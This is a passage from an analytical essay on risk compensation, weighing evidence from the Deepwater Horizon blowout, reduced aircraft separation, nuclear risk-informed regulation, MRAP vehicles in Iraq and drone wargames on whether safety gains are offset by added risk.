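The National Commission lists nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo. Each had a safer alternative, and seven saved time. Hopkins notes that the well was far behind schedule, and Guide's complaint about the ten hours shows that people were keeping track of time. Cost pressure explains these choices without assuming that the blowout preventer encouraged people to take more risks. Similarly, higher metal prices made American mines more dangerous without any new safeguard.

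The list of nine decisions isn't a fair sample, though, because the investigators started from an explosion and looked for decisions that had made it more likely. It leaves out BP's decision to give up 1,840 feet of planned drilling when it thought the rock was too fragile. The National Commission could not say whether anyone knowingly chose a riskier option because it was cheaper. It criticized BP for having no formal system for checking that quicker methods were equally safe.

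Poor preparation may explain the misread test better than cost or reliance on a backup. Government rules did not require a negative-pressure test, and neither BP nor Transocean had written procedures for interpreting one. One of BP's two supervisors was on his first tour on the rig, and BP had not told the crew how difficult the cement job had been. The supervisors apparently didn't call anyone on shore about the strange readings. BP had also told the crew to use leftover fluid to separate the mud from the seawater, partly so that BP could dump the fluid at sea instead of paying to treat it as hazardous waste. That fluid may have blocked the second pipe, which would explain why the pipe showed no flow.

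The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by the National Commission's lawyers, similarly traces the technical failures to management. It says the BP supervisors accepted a "facially implausible" theory partly because experienced crew members suggested it. Once they had accepted it, they had no reason to think they were taking a risk. This counts against any account in which the crew knowingly used up a safety margin.

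BP and Transocean executives were touring the rig during the test. They had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day's work because of an injury. At least one visitor noticed that the crew was having trouble, but the tour moved on. Hopkins argues that companies can focus so much on personal injuries, such as slips and falls, that they neglect rare disasters, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists safety indicators among the main issues in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The rig's injury record shows that people were wearing their harnesses and watching their step, but it gives little information about whether a crew can interpret a pressure test. This record may have led the executives to overestimate the rig's safety, but nobody has shown that they approved a particular risk as a result.

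American law also limited what BP could expect to pay. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company responsible for an offshore spill had to pay for the whole clean-up but no more than $75 million for other damage, such as lost income from fishing and tourism. The limit did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. Such a cap creates moral hazard, and the study of fuel tanks suggests businesses respond to such incentives.

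The $75 million cap probably gave a company as large as BP little protection. BP agreed not to rely on it and set up a $20 billion fund for claims. Hopkins reports that BP's shares lost half their value and that the company later estimated its compensation and fines at over $40 billion. A careful board would have known that a major spill could cost far more than the cap. Small companies may have less to fear, with or without a cap, because they can go bankrupt before paying in full. The cap had been the same for two decades and applied to every operator, so it might explain why the whole industry took less care than the public would have wanted, but it hardly explains why one team fitted six centralizers.

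The government has since raised the cap for inflation, to about $168 million in 2023. The government has a similar problem with old wells and platforms, which must eventually be dismantled. A 2024 rule required companies to provide financial security for this work unless they had an investment-grade credit rating or reserves worth more than three times the estimated cost. In 2026 the government proposed easier terms, according to Mondaq's *BOEM proposes to loosen supplemental financial assurance requirements*. The change could leave taxpayers or other companies paying more of the cost.

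### Into deeper water

The choice to drill in deep water is separate from the choices made on a particular well. Even if every crew stayed careful, better equipment could increase the number of dangerous wells by making them possible. The Deepwater Horizon used thrusters and satellite navigation instead of anchors to hold its position in about 5,000 feet of water. According to the American Geosciences Institute's *Technological and environmental challenges in increasingly deep water*, companies can now produce oil in more than 10,000 feet of water, over 100 miles from shore.

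It is difficult to say how much of the move into deeper water was a response to safety. A blowout preventer on the seabed is a safety device, but companies also could not drill there responsibly without one. They also went deeper because the deposits were large and many shallow fields were running down. BP thought Macondo held at least 50 million barrels. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes the industry's technologies for building such wells as impressive and finds that workable solutions existed for the problems at Macondo. If so, drilling in deep water did not make a disaster unavoidable, though it left less room for bad decisions.

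The government made the clearest appeal to the safety record. At the end of March 2010, President Obama announced plans to open more of the American coast to drilling. On 2 April, 18 days before the blowout, he defended them by saying that modern oil rigs generally didn't cause spills and used very advanced technology. Obama had authority over how much drilling to allow, and he gave better safety as a reason to allow more. No decision-maker in the Macondo records quite does this. But Obama also wanted votes for a climate bill and more domestic oil, and he might have made the same proposal even if the safety record had been worse. After the blowout, his administration withdrew much of the plan.

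Lucija Muehlenbachs, Mark Cohen and Todd Gerarden estimated how risk changes with depth in *The impact of water depth on safety and environmental performance* (2013). They used incidents that companies reported on production platforms in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2010, including blowouts, injuries and oil spills. An earlier version, *Preliminary Empirical Assessment of Offshore Production Platforms in the Gulf of Mexico* (2011), covers 3,020 platforms. The economists compared platforms at different depths, controlling for age, number of producing wells, oil and gas output and other characteristics. For an average platform, each additional 100 feet of water raised the probability of a reported incident by 8.5 percent.

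If that increase compounds, a platform in water 1,000 feet deeper is about 2.3 times as likely to report an incident. Suppose new equipment cuts the risk at any given depth by 30 percent, and a company responds by building its next platform in water 500 feet deeper. The extra depth raises the risk by about 50 percent, so the new platform is about 5 percent more likely to have an incident than the old one. For that platform, the extra depth offsets 118 percent of the safety gain. Building about 440 feet deeper would have offset the whole gain.

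This calculation assumes that depth itself caused the incidents, but the evidence is only a correlation. Platforms in deep water may differ in ways that the controls miss, and the large companies that run many of them may report incidents more thoroughly. The estimate also isn't the risk of another disaster like Macondo, because the incidents range from minor injuries to blowouts and the data come from production platforms, whereas the Deepwater Horizon was a mobile drilling rig.

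The study also does not show that oil from deep water is more dangerous per barrel. It compares platforms with the same output, but one large deepwater platform may replace many small ones near the coast. A company that made this change could have more incidents per platform and fewer in total. The economists measured how incidents vary with depth and did not examine whether safer equipment led companies to move into deeper water.

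### Rules since 2010

In May 2010 the Interior Department suspended drilling of new wells in more than 500 feet of water. A federal judge blocked the order in June, and the department issued a revised one in July and lifted it in October. The moratorium reduced exposure to blowouts by halting this drilling. It does not show whether companies had become more cautious, because the government required them to stop.

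The same autumn, the government made negative-pressure tests compulsory on many wells and required every operator to have a safety and environmental management system, under which a company analyses hazards in writing, reviews changes to its procedures and has auditors check the results. This requirement responded directly to Macondo, where BP had repeatedly changed its plan for leaving the well and had not formally reviewed the changes. The government also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both promoted and regulated drilling. In 2016 it added a Well Control Rule with stricter requirements for blowout preventers.

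In a draft report that April, quoted by the safety magazine ISHN (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" still existed in the Gulf. The Board also thought the new rules put too little of the responsibility for reducing risk on companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB* (2016). If the Board was right, much of the industry had never become very cautious, so later carelessness would not necessarily mean that caution had faded.

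The first Trump administration revised the Well Control Rule in 2019. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had argued that the changes would improve safety, according to *Rollback*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. The Interior Department under President Biden said the 2019 revision had weakened some protections, and it tightened the rule again in August 2023.

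After Trump returned to office, the Interior Department told its officials to suspend, revise or rescind the 2023 rule in an order called "Unleashing American Energy", according to the list of planned rules from its Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2025). The list also includes an update to the safety management rules that would add requirements for audits and cybersecurity, so not all of the planned changes would loosen regulation.

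The proposal that followed in February 2026 was narrower than the order. BSEE (2026) says it would change how companies submit data on equipment failures, how soon they must begin to analyse a failure, and what records they keep on independent inspectors. It says the operating requirements for blowout preventers would stay the same and safety would not suffer. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* describes the same proposal as relaxing certain requirements. Both descriptions may be accurate, since slower or less informative failure reports would not damage the equipment but could delay the discovery of a faulty valve.

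Other changes went further. In July 2026 the department merged its two offshore bureaus. Critics said this reversed key reforms made after the disaster, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). In August the department proposed easing the 2016 rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including some on blowout preventers. This was the second such attempt by a Trump administration, according to Anchondo's *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (2026). In the proposal, BSEE and its sister bureau, BOEM, describe reducing "unnecessary burdens" while keeping exploration safe.

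Party politics explains the changes in drilling rules since 2010 better than fading memory of the disaster does. The government tightened the rules in 2010 and 2016, loosened them in 2019, tightened them in 2023 and moved to loosen them again in 2026. Each change of direction followed a change of president, whereas rules driven mainly by fading memory should have weakened steadily. Memory may still play a part, because a president would probably have found it much harder to relax the rules in the summer of 2010. The officials who loosened the rules said that safety would be unaffected, not that wells had become so safe that the country could accept more risk. This makes the changes hard to count as deliberate risk compensation, even if they do increase the danger.

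The accident record can't settle the matter yet. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) reviews the public data on occupational safety (injuries such as falls) and process safety (losses of control over oil and gas). Only the process safety data bear closely on blowouts, and the worst blowouts are very rare. If a disaster like Macondo happened once every 20 years on average and nothing had improved since 2010, there would be a 45 percent chance of going 16 years without another.

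Failures of individual barriers are more common and would give earlier warning. Researchers could compare, before and after a company installs better equipment, how often its blowout preventers fail their tests, how quickly its crews notice kicks, and how often it asks for exceptions to the rules. They would need complete failure reports, and the government is proposing to change the rules for those reports.

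## Air traffic and nuclear power, where rules set the permitted risk

At Macondo, the drilling regulator quickly let BP set a cement plug deeper because BP offered to make it longer. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also let organizations give up one protection because another has improved, but they usually ask for an estimate of the resulting risk first and compare it with a written limit. This process leaves records, which make these decisions easier to study than those at NASA or BP.

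### Halving the gap between airliners

Air traffic controllers keep planes apart partly by giving them different heights. SKYbrary's *Separation Standards* gives the standard minimum gap as 1,000 feet up to flight level 290 (about 29,000 feet) and 2,000 feet above it. The gap doubles because altimeters infer height from air pressure. Pressure changes less with each foot in thin air, so the same error in measuring pressure produces a larger error in height.

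The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, began studying in the late 1970s whether 1,000 feet of vertical separation would be enough at cruising height too, according to its *Specimen Air Traffic Control Operations Manual* (2004). Altimeters and autopilots had improved, and airlines would benefit from the change. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) covers flight levels 290 to 410, or roughly 29,000 to 41,000 feet. Reducing the gap from 2,000 feet to 1,000 raises the number of usable heights in that band from seven to 13, so more planes can fly close to the height where they burn the least fuel. Controllers began using the smaller gap over the North Atlantic in 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in the United States in 2005. With a few exceptions, planes need approved height-keeping equipment to fly there.

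To decide whether the equipment was good enough, ICAO used a risk target, which it calls a target level of safety. For collisions due to errors in altimeters and height-keeping equipment, the usual target is at most 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. When mistakes by pilots and controllers are included, it is 5 per billion. Whether a given gap meets the target depends on how often planes pass each other and how accurately they fly. In simplified form:

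*collision risk per flight hour = passings per hour × chance of overlapping sideways × chance of overlapping vertically*

Suppose a plane passes 2.5 others an hour on the next level up or down, and one in 17 of them passes directly above or below it. To meet the equipment target, the chance that height errors bring two such planes together must be below about 1 in 59 million. If traffic grows and the plane passes five others an hour, the limit falls to 1 in 118 million, so equipment that met the target on a quiet route may not meet it when the route gets busier.

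The formula also implies that more accurate navigation can increase the risk of collision. Satellite navigation keeps planes closer to the centre of their route, which makes them more likely to be directly above one another. If that probability doubles from one in 17 to two in 17, so does the collision risk, although nobody has become less careful. Pilots on many ocean routes now fly up to two nautical miles to the right of the centre line to restore some of the lost spread.

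Nobody can observe a chance of 1 in 59 million directly. Regional monitoring agencies estimate it by measuring how far planes stray from their assigned heights, partly with ground stations, and extrapolating to the much larger errors that would cause a collision. Air traffic authorities must also report large height deviations, such as a plane climbing to the wrong level after a misunderstanding. ICAO lists 25 reports from the corridor between Europe and South America in 2025 and describes such deviations as main contributors to the risk of a mid-air collision. A better altimeter doesn't help a pilot who has misheard an instruction. With nearly twice as many levels in use, a plane that climbs too far is also more likely to enter one that another plane is using.

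The estimates are still reassuring, at least in the Middle East. MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026), by the region's monitoring agency, puts both the equipment risk and the overall risk well below ICAO's targets. A clean accident record alone would be much weaker evidence, because a region with 2 million flight hours a year would average only one fatal accident a century even if its risk were exactly at the overall target.

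Reduced separation comes closer to meeting the three tests for risk compensation than the cases from factories, spaceflight or drilling. Planes kept to their assigned heights more accurately, the authorities halved the vertical gap in response, and monitoring agencies estimate the risk that remains. Calculating the offset would also require knowing the risk if the same planes still flew 2,000 feet apart. That risk would presumably be lower, in which case some of the safety gain went into capacity and fuel savings. If height errors had exactly halved, the new gap would be the same multiple of a typical error as the old one, and little or none of the gain would remain as extra safety.

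The gap could shrink again. Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, studied a cut to 500 feet for planes that measure their height by satellite. They found that the smaller gap could in theory meet the target by a small margin while doubling capacity and saving fuel. Regulators would first have to deal with jammed and faked satellite signals, liability, and problems with the systems that warn pilots of a possible collision.

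### Small increases in nuclear risk

Nuclear operators in the United States can make similar exchanges one plant at a time. A plant's licence requires particular equipment, tests and repair times, and the operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to relax many of these requirements. In 1997 the NRC's staff asked its commissioners to settle several policy questions, including how to treat even very small increases in risk (NRC, 1997). *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (NRC, 1998) announced the agency's answer, Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide lets operators support their requests with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the events that could start an accident, traces the further failures that would make each one serious, and adds up the chances.

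The 2018 revision of the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* uses two main measures. Core-damage frequency is the model's predicted rate of severe damage to the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is the predicted rate of large escapes of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The table converts the guide's limits on core damage into events per million reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year.

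| Increase in core-damage frequency | NRC's usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are a tenth as high, and a change should meet both sets.

Suppose a plant has an estimated core-damage frequency of 40 per million reactor-years and a large early release frequency of 2. Its operator wants to test a backup pump every three months instead of every month. The model predicts that this will raise the core-damage frequency by 3 and the large early release frequency by 0.2. Both increases fall in the middle band, and the new totals of 43 and 2.2 are below the ceilings of 100 and 10. The NRC could approve the change if it also satisfied the guide's other principles, which require it to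 comply with existing regulations or come with a request for an exemption, keep several layers of defence, leave sufficient safety margins, and include a plan for monitoring its effects.

The same operator then asks to remove a backup generator, which would add 20 to the core-damage frequency. The total would be 60, far below 100, but the NRC would normally refuse because the increase is more than 10. A plant therefore can't use its whole spare allowance at once. The operator also shouldn't be able to get the same increase through five requests that each add 4, because the guide tells decision-makers to track the cumulative effect of changes.

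Operators can also combine a change that lowers risk with one that raises it. For example, a plant could install a better pump, which lowers its core-damage frequency by 5 units, and test it less often, which adds 3. Risk still falls by 2 units, but the reduced testing offsets 60 percent of the pump's benefit. Under the guide, such a package shouldn't raise the risk from the accident sequences that already matter most, even if total risk falls. Nor should an operator accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam-generator tube, in return for better protection against unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

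The thresholds can create risk compensation. Suppose a plant with a total of 120 improves its flood protection and brings the total down to 60. It now qualifies for changes in the middle band, which it could not make before. If it makes one that adds 9, it loses 15 percent of the improvement. The operator would be taking more risk because of a new safeguard, with the regulator's permission and the amount on record.

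The NRC says it could have written a looser rule that let operators drop any measure not needed for adequate protection if the measure barely reduced risk or was too expensive for its benefit. It allows only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems continue to appear. It describes the boundaries in the table as deliberately blurry and keeps some discretion near them, but operators who may approve a change themselves must treat the limits as firm.

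### Nuclear plants after deregulation

A regulatory limit might not restrain an owner who earns more by running a reactor harder. Beginning in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Others expected them to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns, as Hausman (2011) reports in an early version of her study.

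In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in several measures of safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that utilities kept. For instance, if unplanned shutdowns fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, she would attribute only two of the four avoided shutdowns to the sales, because the reactors that weren't sold also had two fewer. She found that safety improved after the sales, while the reactors generated more electricity.

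In her account for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman says more cautiously that safety didn't get worse and may have improved. Lei and Tsai re-examined the question in *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* (2019), and Hausman published a response in the same journal. Her cautious version is probably safer to rely on, and it still counts against the original fear that deregulation would make nuclear plants less safe.

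This result seems to conflict with the evidence from American metal mines, where higher prices led to more injuries. The difference may be that a miner's broken arm need not stop production for long, while a fault in a reactor's safety equipment can shut down the whole plant, leaving an owner in a competitive market with no power from it to sell. Hausman likewise argues that managers in these markets have an interest in avoiding incidents. More output and better safety can therefore go together, at least for faults that cause shutdowns.

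The study provides little evidence about the worst accidents because they are so rare. If 100 reactors each had a core-damage frequency of 40 per million reactor-years, there would be one such accident every 250 years on average. The NRC also supervised both groups of reactors throughout, so the comparison shows how owners responded to competition under a strict regulator. It isn't a direct test of risk compensation, because the sales gave owners a stronger reason to produce electricity but didn't make production safer.

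### One pilot in the cruise

Large airliners need two pilots, and the longest flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of two pilots fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. They justify this by arguing that automation has made planes more resilient and supports pilots better. According to EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the change could allow longer flights with a crew of two. European regulators have so far declined the proposal, and EASA will agree only if the level of safety is at least equal to today's.

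The agency commissioned research from Dutch and German aerospace centres. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a survey, earlier studies and two simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety.

A pilot who falls ill may not be able to call for help. One simulation study suggested that the other pilot notices in about 90 seconds on average, partly by spotting odd behavior and asking questions. Cameras and heart monitors can't yet match that, especially when the illness is partial or subtle. Software that monitors for unusual control inputs would also be slow to detect a problem while the plane is cruising, because the pilot may not need to touch the controls for a long time.

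The sleeping pilot can't take over at once either, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The procedure in one experiment kept the woken pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants had difficulty following it. Some thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit and watch during an emergency. The other simulator experiment did not find that grogginess made crews perform worse after an interrupted rest, but it had few participants, and in its engine-fire scenario the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

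A lone pilot also has nobody to check his decisions. In one simulated flight, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks are another problem. The flying pilot couldn't leave the seat during the rest period, which would last two to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

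Rutten and colleagues did not quantify any loss of safety from the proposal. The manufacturers hadn't given them details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. They also expected little economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. If the researchers had needed to prove that the change was dangerous, the same gaps in the evidence would have favored the manufacturers.

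In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). That June, the agency announced that it needed more research and new technology before going further (AIN, 2025, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*). The pilots' union ALPA, whose members' jobs are at stake, credits its own campaign for the delay. In *RCO update the fight to keep two pilots on the flight deck* (ALPA, 2025), the union's president recalls talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and says the push has stalled.

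EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. It says the technology must first be shown to improve safety with two pilots on board. If it works, passengers will be safer in the meantime, and regulators can measure the gain before deciding whether airlines may offset any of it by flying with one pilot. Airlines could offset the whole gain if regulators require one pilot in a smart cockpit to be only as safe as two in today's cockpit, but none of it if the standard is two pilots in a smart cockpit.

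### Whether a risk target causes compensation

The wording of a regulator's risk limit determines how much of a safety gain an organization may offset by taking more risk. Suppose a new device cuts an activity's risk from 10 accidents per million hours to 6.

| Rule | Highest permitted risk | Largest offset |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below a fixed ceiling of 12 | 12 | 150% |
| Be as safe as before the device | 10 | 100% |
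| Add no more than 1 to the new level | 7 | 25% |
| Be as safe as current practice with the device | 6 | 0% |

ICAO's target works like a fixed ceiling on risk, while the NRC sets a ceiling and also limits each increase. An organization well below a fixed ceiling can take more risk than it did before a safety improvement and still comply.

A numerical risk target can encourage compensation by giving commercial value to the gap between actual and permitted risk. When the rule required 2,000 feet of vertical separation, an airline with excellent altimeters couldn't use them to fly closer to other planes. A numerical target gave ICAO a way to approve 1,000 feet and gives researchers a way to argue for 500. One stated aim of the NRC's policy on risk assessment is to reduce "unnecessary conservatism."

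But organizations can also use up safety gains without a target, and they may then add more risk than the gains removed, as Trammell's model illustrates. If a regulator required the firm with k = 1 to have at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the firm could produce only about 0.21 units at S = 2 and 0.42 at S = 4. It would like to produce far more, so it goes right up to the limit in both cases and the chance of disaster stays at 10 percent. The offset is complete, as in Wilde's theory, except that regulations set the target instead of people themselves. Without the limit, the chance of disaster would be 39 percent at S = 2 and 53 percent at S = 4, so a firm that offsets every safety gain under a strict limit can still be much safer than one without a limit.

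The target does harm if the organization would otherwise have stayed well below it, perhaps because its engineers preferred a wide margin and now find it hard to justify one that the rules don't require. Researchers could check for this by comparing plants' estimated core-damage frequencies before and after 1998, allowing for changes in the models. A fall would suggest that operators kept most of their safety improvements, while a cluster of plants just below 100 would suggest that operators were treating the ceiling as a goal.

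All of this depends on estimating risk well, which is easiest for height-keeping. Thousands of planes fly the same routes with similar equipment, and agencies can measure their errors every day, though they still have to extrapolate to the rare large ones. A reactor model covers many accidents that have never happened, but it can't include failures nobody has thought of. That is one reason the NRC requires several layers of defence even when the calculated risk is low. The researchers couldn't produce a convincing estimate for the lone pilot, and AI companies face the same difficulty with release thresholds.

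A numerical limit also gives applicants a reason to prefer low risk estimates, particularly if they do the calculations themselves. The NRC makes operators justify their methods and expects the data to be open to public review. The Shuttle program shows why these checks matter. A NASA official set aside a contractor's estimate for the boosters and assumed a failure rate at least 25 times lower. If a limit had fallen between the two figures, the Shuttle would have met it only on the official's estimate.

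## Armoured vehicles, drones and nuclear guards

Engineers can measure an altimeter's errors and estimate how often they will cause a collision, but soldiers and nuclear guards face people who study each new protection and look for a way around it. Safety gains can therefore disappear because an enemy changed tactics, even if the protected side behaves exactly as before.

### Heavier trucks in Iraq

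Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan killed many American soldiers with improvised explosive devices (IEDs), often buried in roads. The Army's usual light truck, the Humvee, has a flat underside that does little to deflect such a blast. From 2007 the Pentagon spent at least $45 billion on nearly 27,000 mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), which have heavier armour and a V-shaped hull. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) reports a claim by Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in a Humvee. He can't have meant this literally, because most people in Humvees survived too. Diplomatic Courier gives a casualty rate, counting dead and injured together, of 22 percent for armoured Humvees and 6 percent for MRAPs.

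A unit that survives more explosions may not lose fewer soldiers overall. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) tested this with restricted military records in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*. The Pentagon made the two economists disguise the country and the vehicles, though they had already named Iraq in their 2010 slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*. The Army first replaced light vehicles costing about $50,000 each with medium ones, Humvees with factory-fitted armour, at $170,000. From late 2007 it replaced many of those with heavy ones, the MRAPs, at $600,000.

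The data cover about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq over 71 months. For each unit and month, the economists knew roughly how many vehicles of each type it had, how far it drove them and how many of its soldiers died. In their most detailed comparisons, they looked at how a unit's deaths changed as its vehicles changed, allowing for what was happening to other units in the same province that month. This adjustment matters because the fighting rose and fell for reasons unrelated to vehicles. Army casualties peaked in month 38, several months before MRAPs arrived in large numbers, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, a decline that had already begun would look like an effect of the MRAPs.

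For infantry, replacing 100 light vehicles with medium ones prevented between 0.04 and 0.43 deaths a month, depending on what else the economists controlled for. The two most detailed comparisons gave 0.36 and 0.43. The economists assumed a vehicle would last three years, so those two estimates amount to 13 to 15 lives saved per 100 vehicles. This matches their later magazine essay, quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, which put the figure at one life for every seven medium vehicles.

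Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones (MRAPs) made almost no further difference. 100 MRAPs would have had to prevent another 0.16 deaths a month to justify their price at $7.5 million per life saved, and none of the infantry estimates came close. But most of the estimates are imprecise, and the MRAPs arrived when there were few deaths left to prevent. The average medium vehicle belonged to a unit that had casualties on 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 days for the average MRAP. Based on a rough calculation, Rohlfs and Sullivan think MRAPs would have been well worth the money in a more violent period.

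Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist who had pressed the Marine Corps to buy MRAPs, rejected the study. He told Breaking Defense that four or five soldiers died in armoured Humvees for every one who died in an MRAP in a similar attack. He also thought the study's sample was too narrow, and argued that MRAPs had forced insurgents to change tactics and attack less often.

Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) agree in a published reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP. They concede that the Army's central count missed some early MRAPs, but doubt there were enough to change the result. Their main objection is that Gayl's comparison starts with the attack and so ignores any effect the vehicles have on when, where and how attacks happen.

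Both sides could be right. Suppose a battalion suffers 40 bomb attacks on its vehicles a year and one in ten kills a soldier, for four deaths. MRAPs cut that chance to one in 40, so the battalion should now lose one soldier a year. If it still loses four, the offset is 100 percent. That would be risk compensation if its commander had sent it down more dangerous roads, where it met 160 attacks instead of 40. It would not be if he had changed nothing and the insurgents had killed three soldiers who were on foot, because attacks on the vehicles rarely worked any more.

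### Whether commanders sent protected units into more danger

Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest that safer vehicles may have made troops more willing to take risks, but they did not measure this. Their closest measure was an estimate of how far units drove after receiving better vehicles.

| Type of unit | Deaths | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Fewer with medium vehicles; little further change with MRAPs | No consistent change |
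| Armoured and cavalry | No clear fall; a rise in some estimates | Less use of tanks and other tracked vehicles |
| Administrative and support | No clear fall | Possibly fewer truck miles with MRAPs |
| Other, such as engineers and military police | Probably fewer with medium vehicles; little further change with MRAPs | More truck miles |

Armoured and cavalry units, which normally rely heavily on tanks, drove their tracked vehicles less once they had better trucks. In the comparison with the most controls, replacing 100 trucks was associated with 0.2 to 0.3 more deaths a month. This would count as risk compensation if commanders decided the new trucks were safe enough for jobs that used to need a tank. Rohlfs and Sullivan point out that tanks have more firepower, which might explain the extra deaths. But according to Diplomatic Courier, the casualty rate was 15 percent in the Army's main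 tank, more than twice the rate in MRAPs. A commander could therefore reasonably have thought he was making his soldiers safer.

Engineers, military police and similar units drove more. For every light vehicle they replaced with an MRAP, their trucks together covered about 600 to 690 more miles a month, while the average truck in the study covered 467. A rule may partly explain this. Later in the period, units used their remaining light vehicles only on bases, so a unit without enough armoured trucks could make fewer trips outside. If so, the Army was letting units accept more exposure because they were better protected, much as ICAO let planes with better altimeters fly closer together. Deaths in these units did not rise noticeably as a result.

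The weight of MRAPs also kept soldiers away from some places. Rohlfs and Sullivan heard of troops avoiding certain dirt roads and bridges, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* mentions reports that older MRAPs stood unused in Afghanistan because they were too big and heavy. When a safeguard makes dangerous missions harder to carry out, there is less room to offset its protection by taking more risk.

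The data can't show whether commanders chose more dangerous missions. A mile through a quiet district counts the same as a mile past a likely ambush, and comparing units within a province doesn't show which of them got the most dangerous roads. Researchers would need patrol orders that give the planned routes and the commander's estimate of the threat. The orders would have to come from battalions that received MRAPs at different times only because of shipping schedules. Armies write such orders, so the records may exist, but they probably aren't public.

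### Drones and retaliation

A drone takes the pilot out of danger. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky to the state using them. If a government approves a drone mission that it would have refused with a crewed aircraft, it is compensating for the pilot's safety.

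In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg studied what happens after a state loses a drone. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

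None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and some joked about the loss. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said, referring to the type of drone. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also decided to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

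Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the seven would have chosen strikes whichever scenario they read, the chance of all three being in the crewed group was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued.

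Two real incidents in 2015 fit the pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. However, Russia may have reacted more strongly to the loss of the jet partly because it was the second shootdown.

The wargames don't test UNIDIR's warning, because the teams never chose whether to send the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg cites other research in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. In the abstract of a talk, *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg combines the two effects, arguing that drones make conflicts between states more frequent but less intense.

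Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. Suppose a state flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival's border. The rival shoots down 5 percent of them, and 40 percent of those losses lead to retaliatory strikes, so there is one round of strikes every five years. Switching to drones cuts the chance of retaliation after a loss to 4 percent, which would mean one round every 50 years if nothing else changed. But if the state then flies 40 missions a year, there is one round every 12.5 years, which offsets a third of the gain. The rival may also be quicker to shoot at a drone, as Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame. If it shoots down 10 percent, there is a round about every six years, and the offset rises to 78 percent. On their own, the state's extra missions account for less than half of that offset, and even with both changes strikes are less frequent than they were with crewed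 aircraft.

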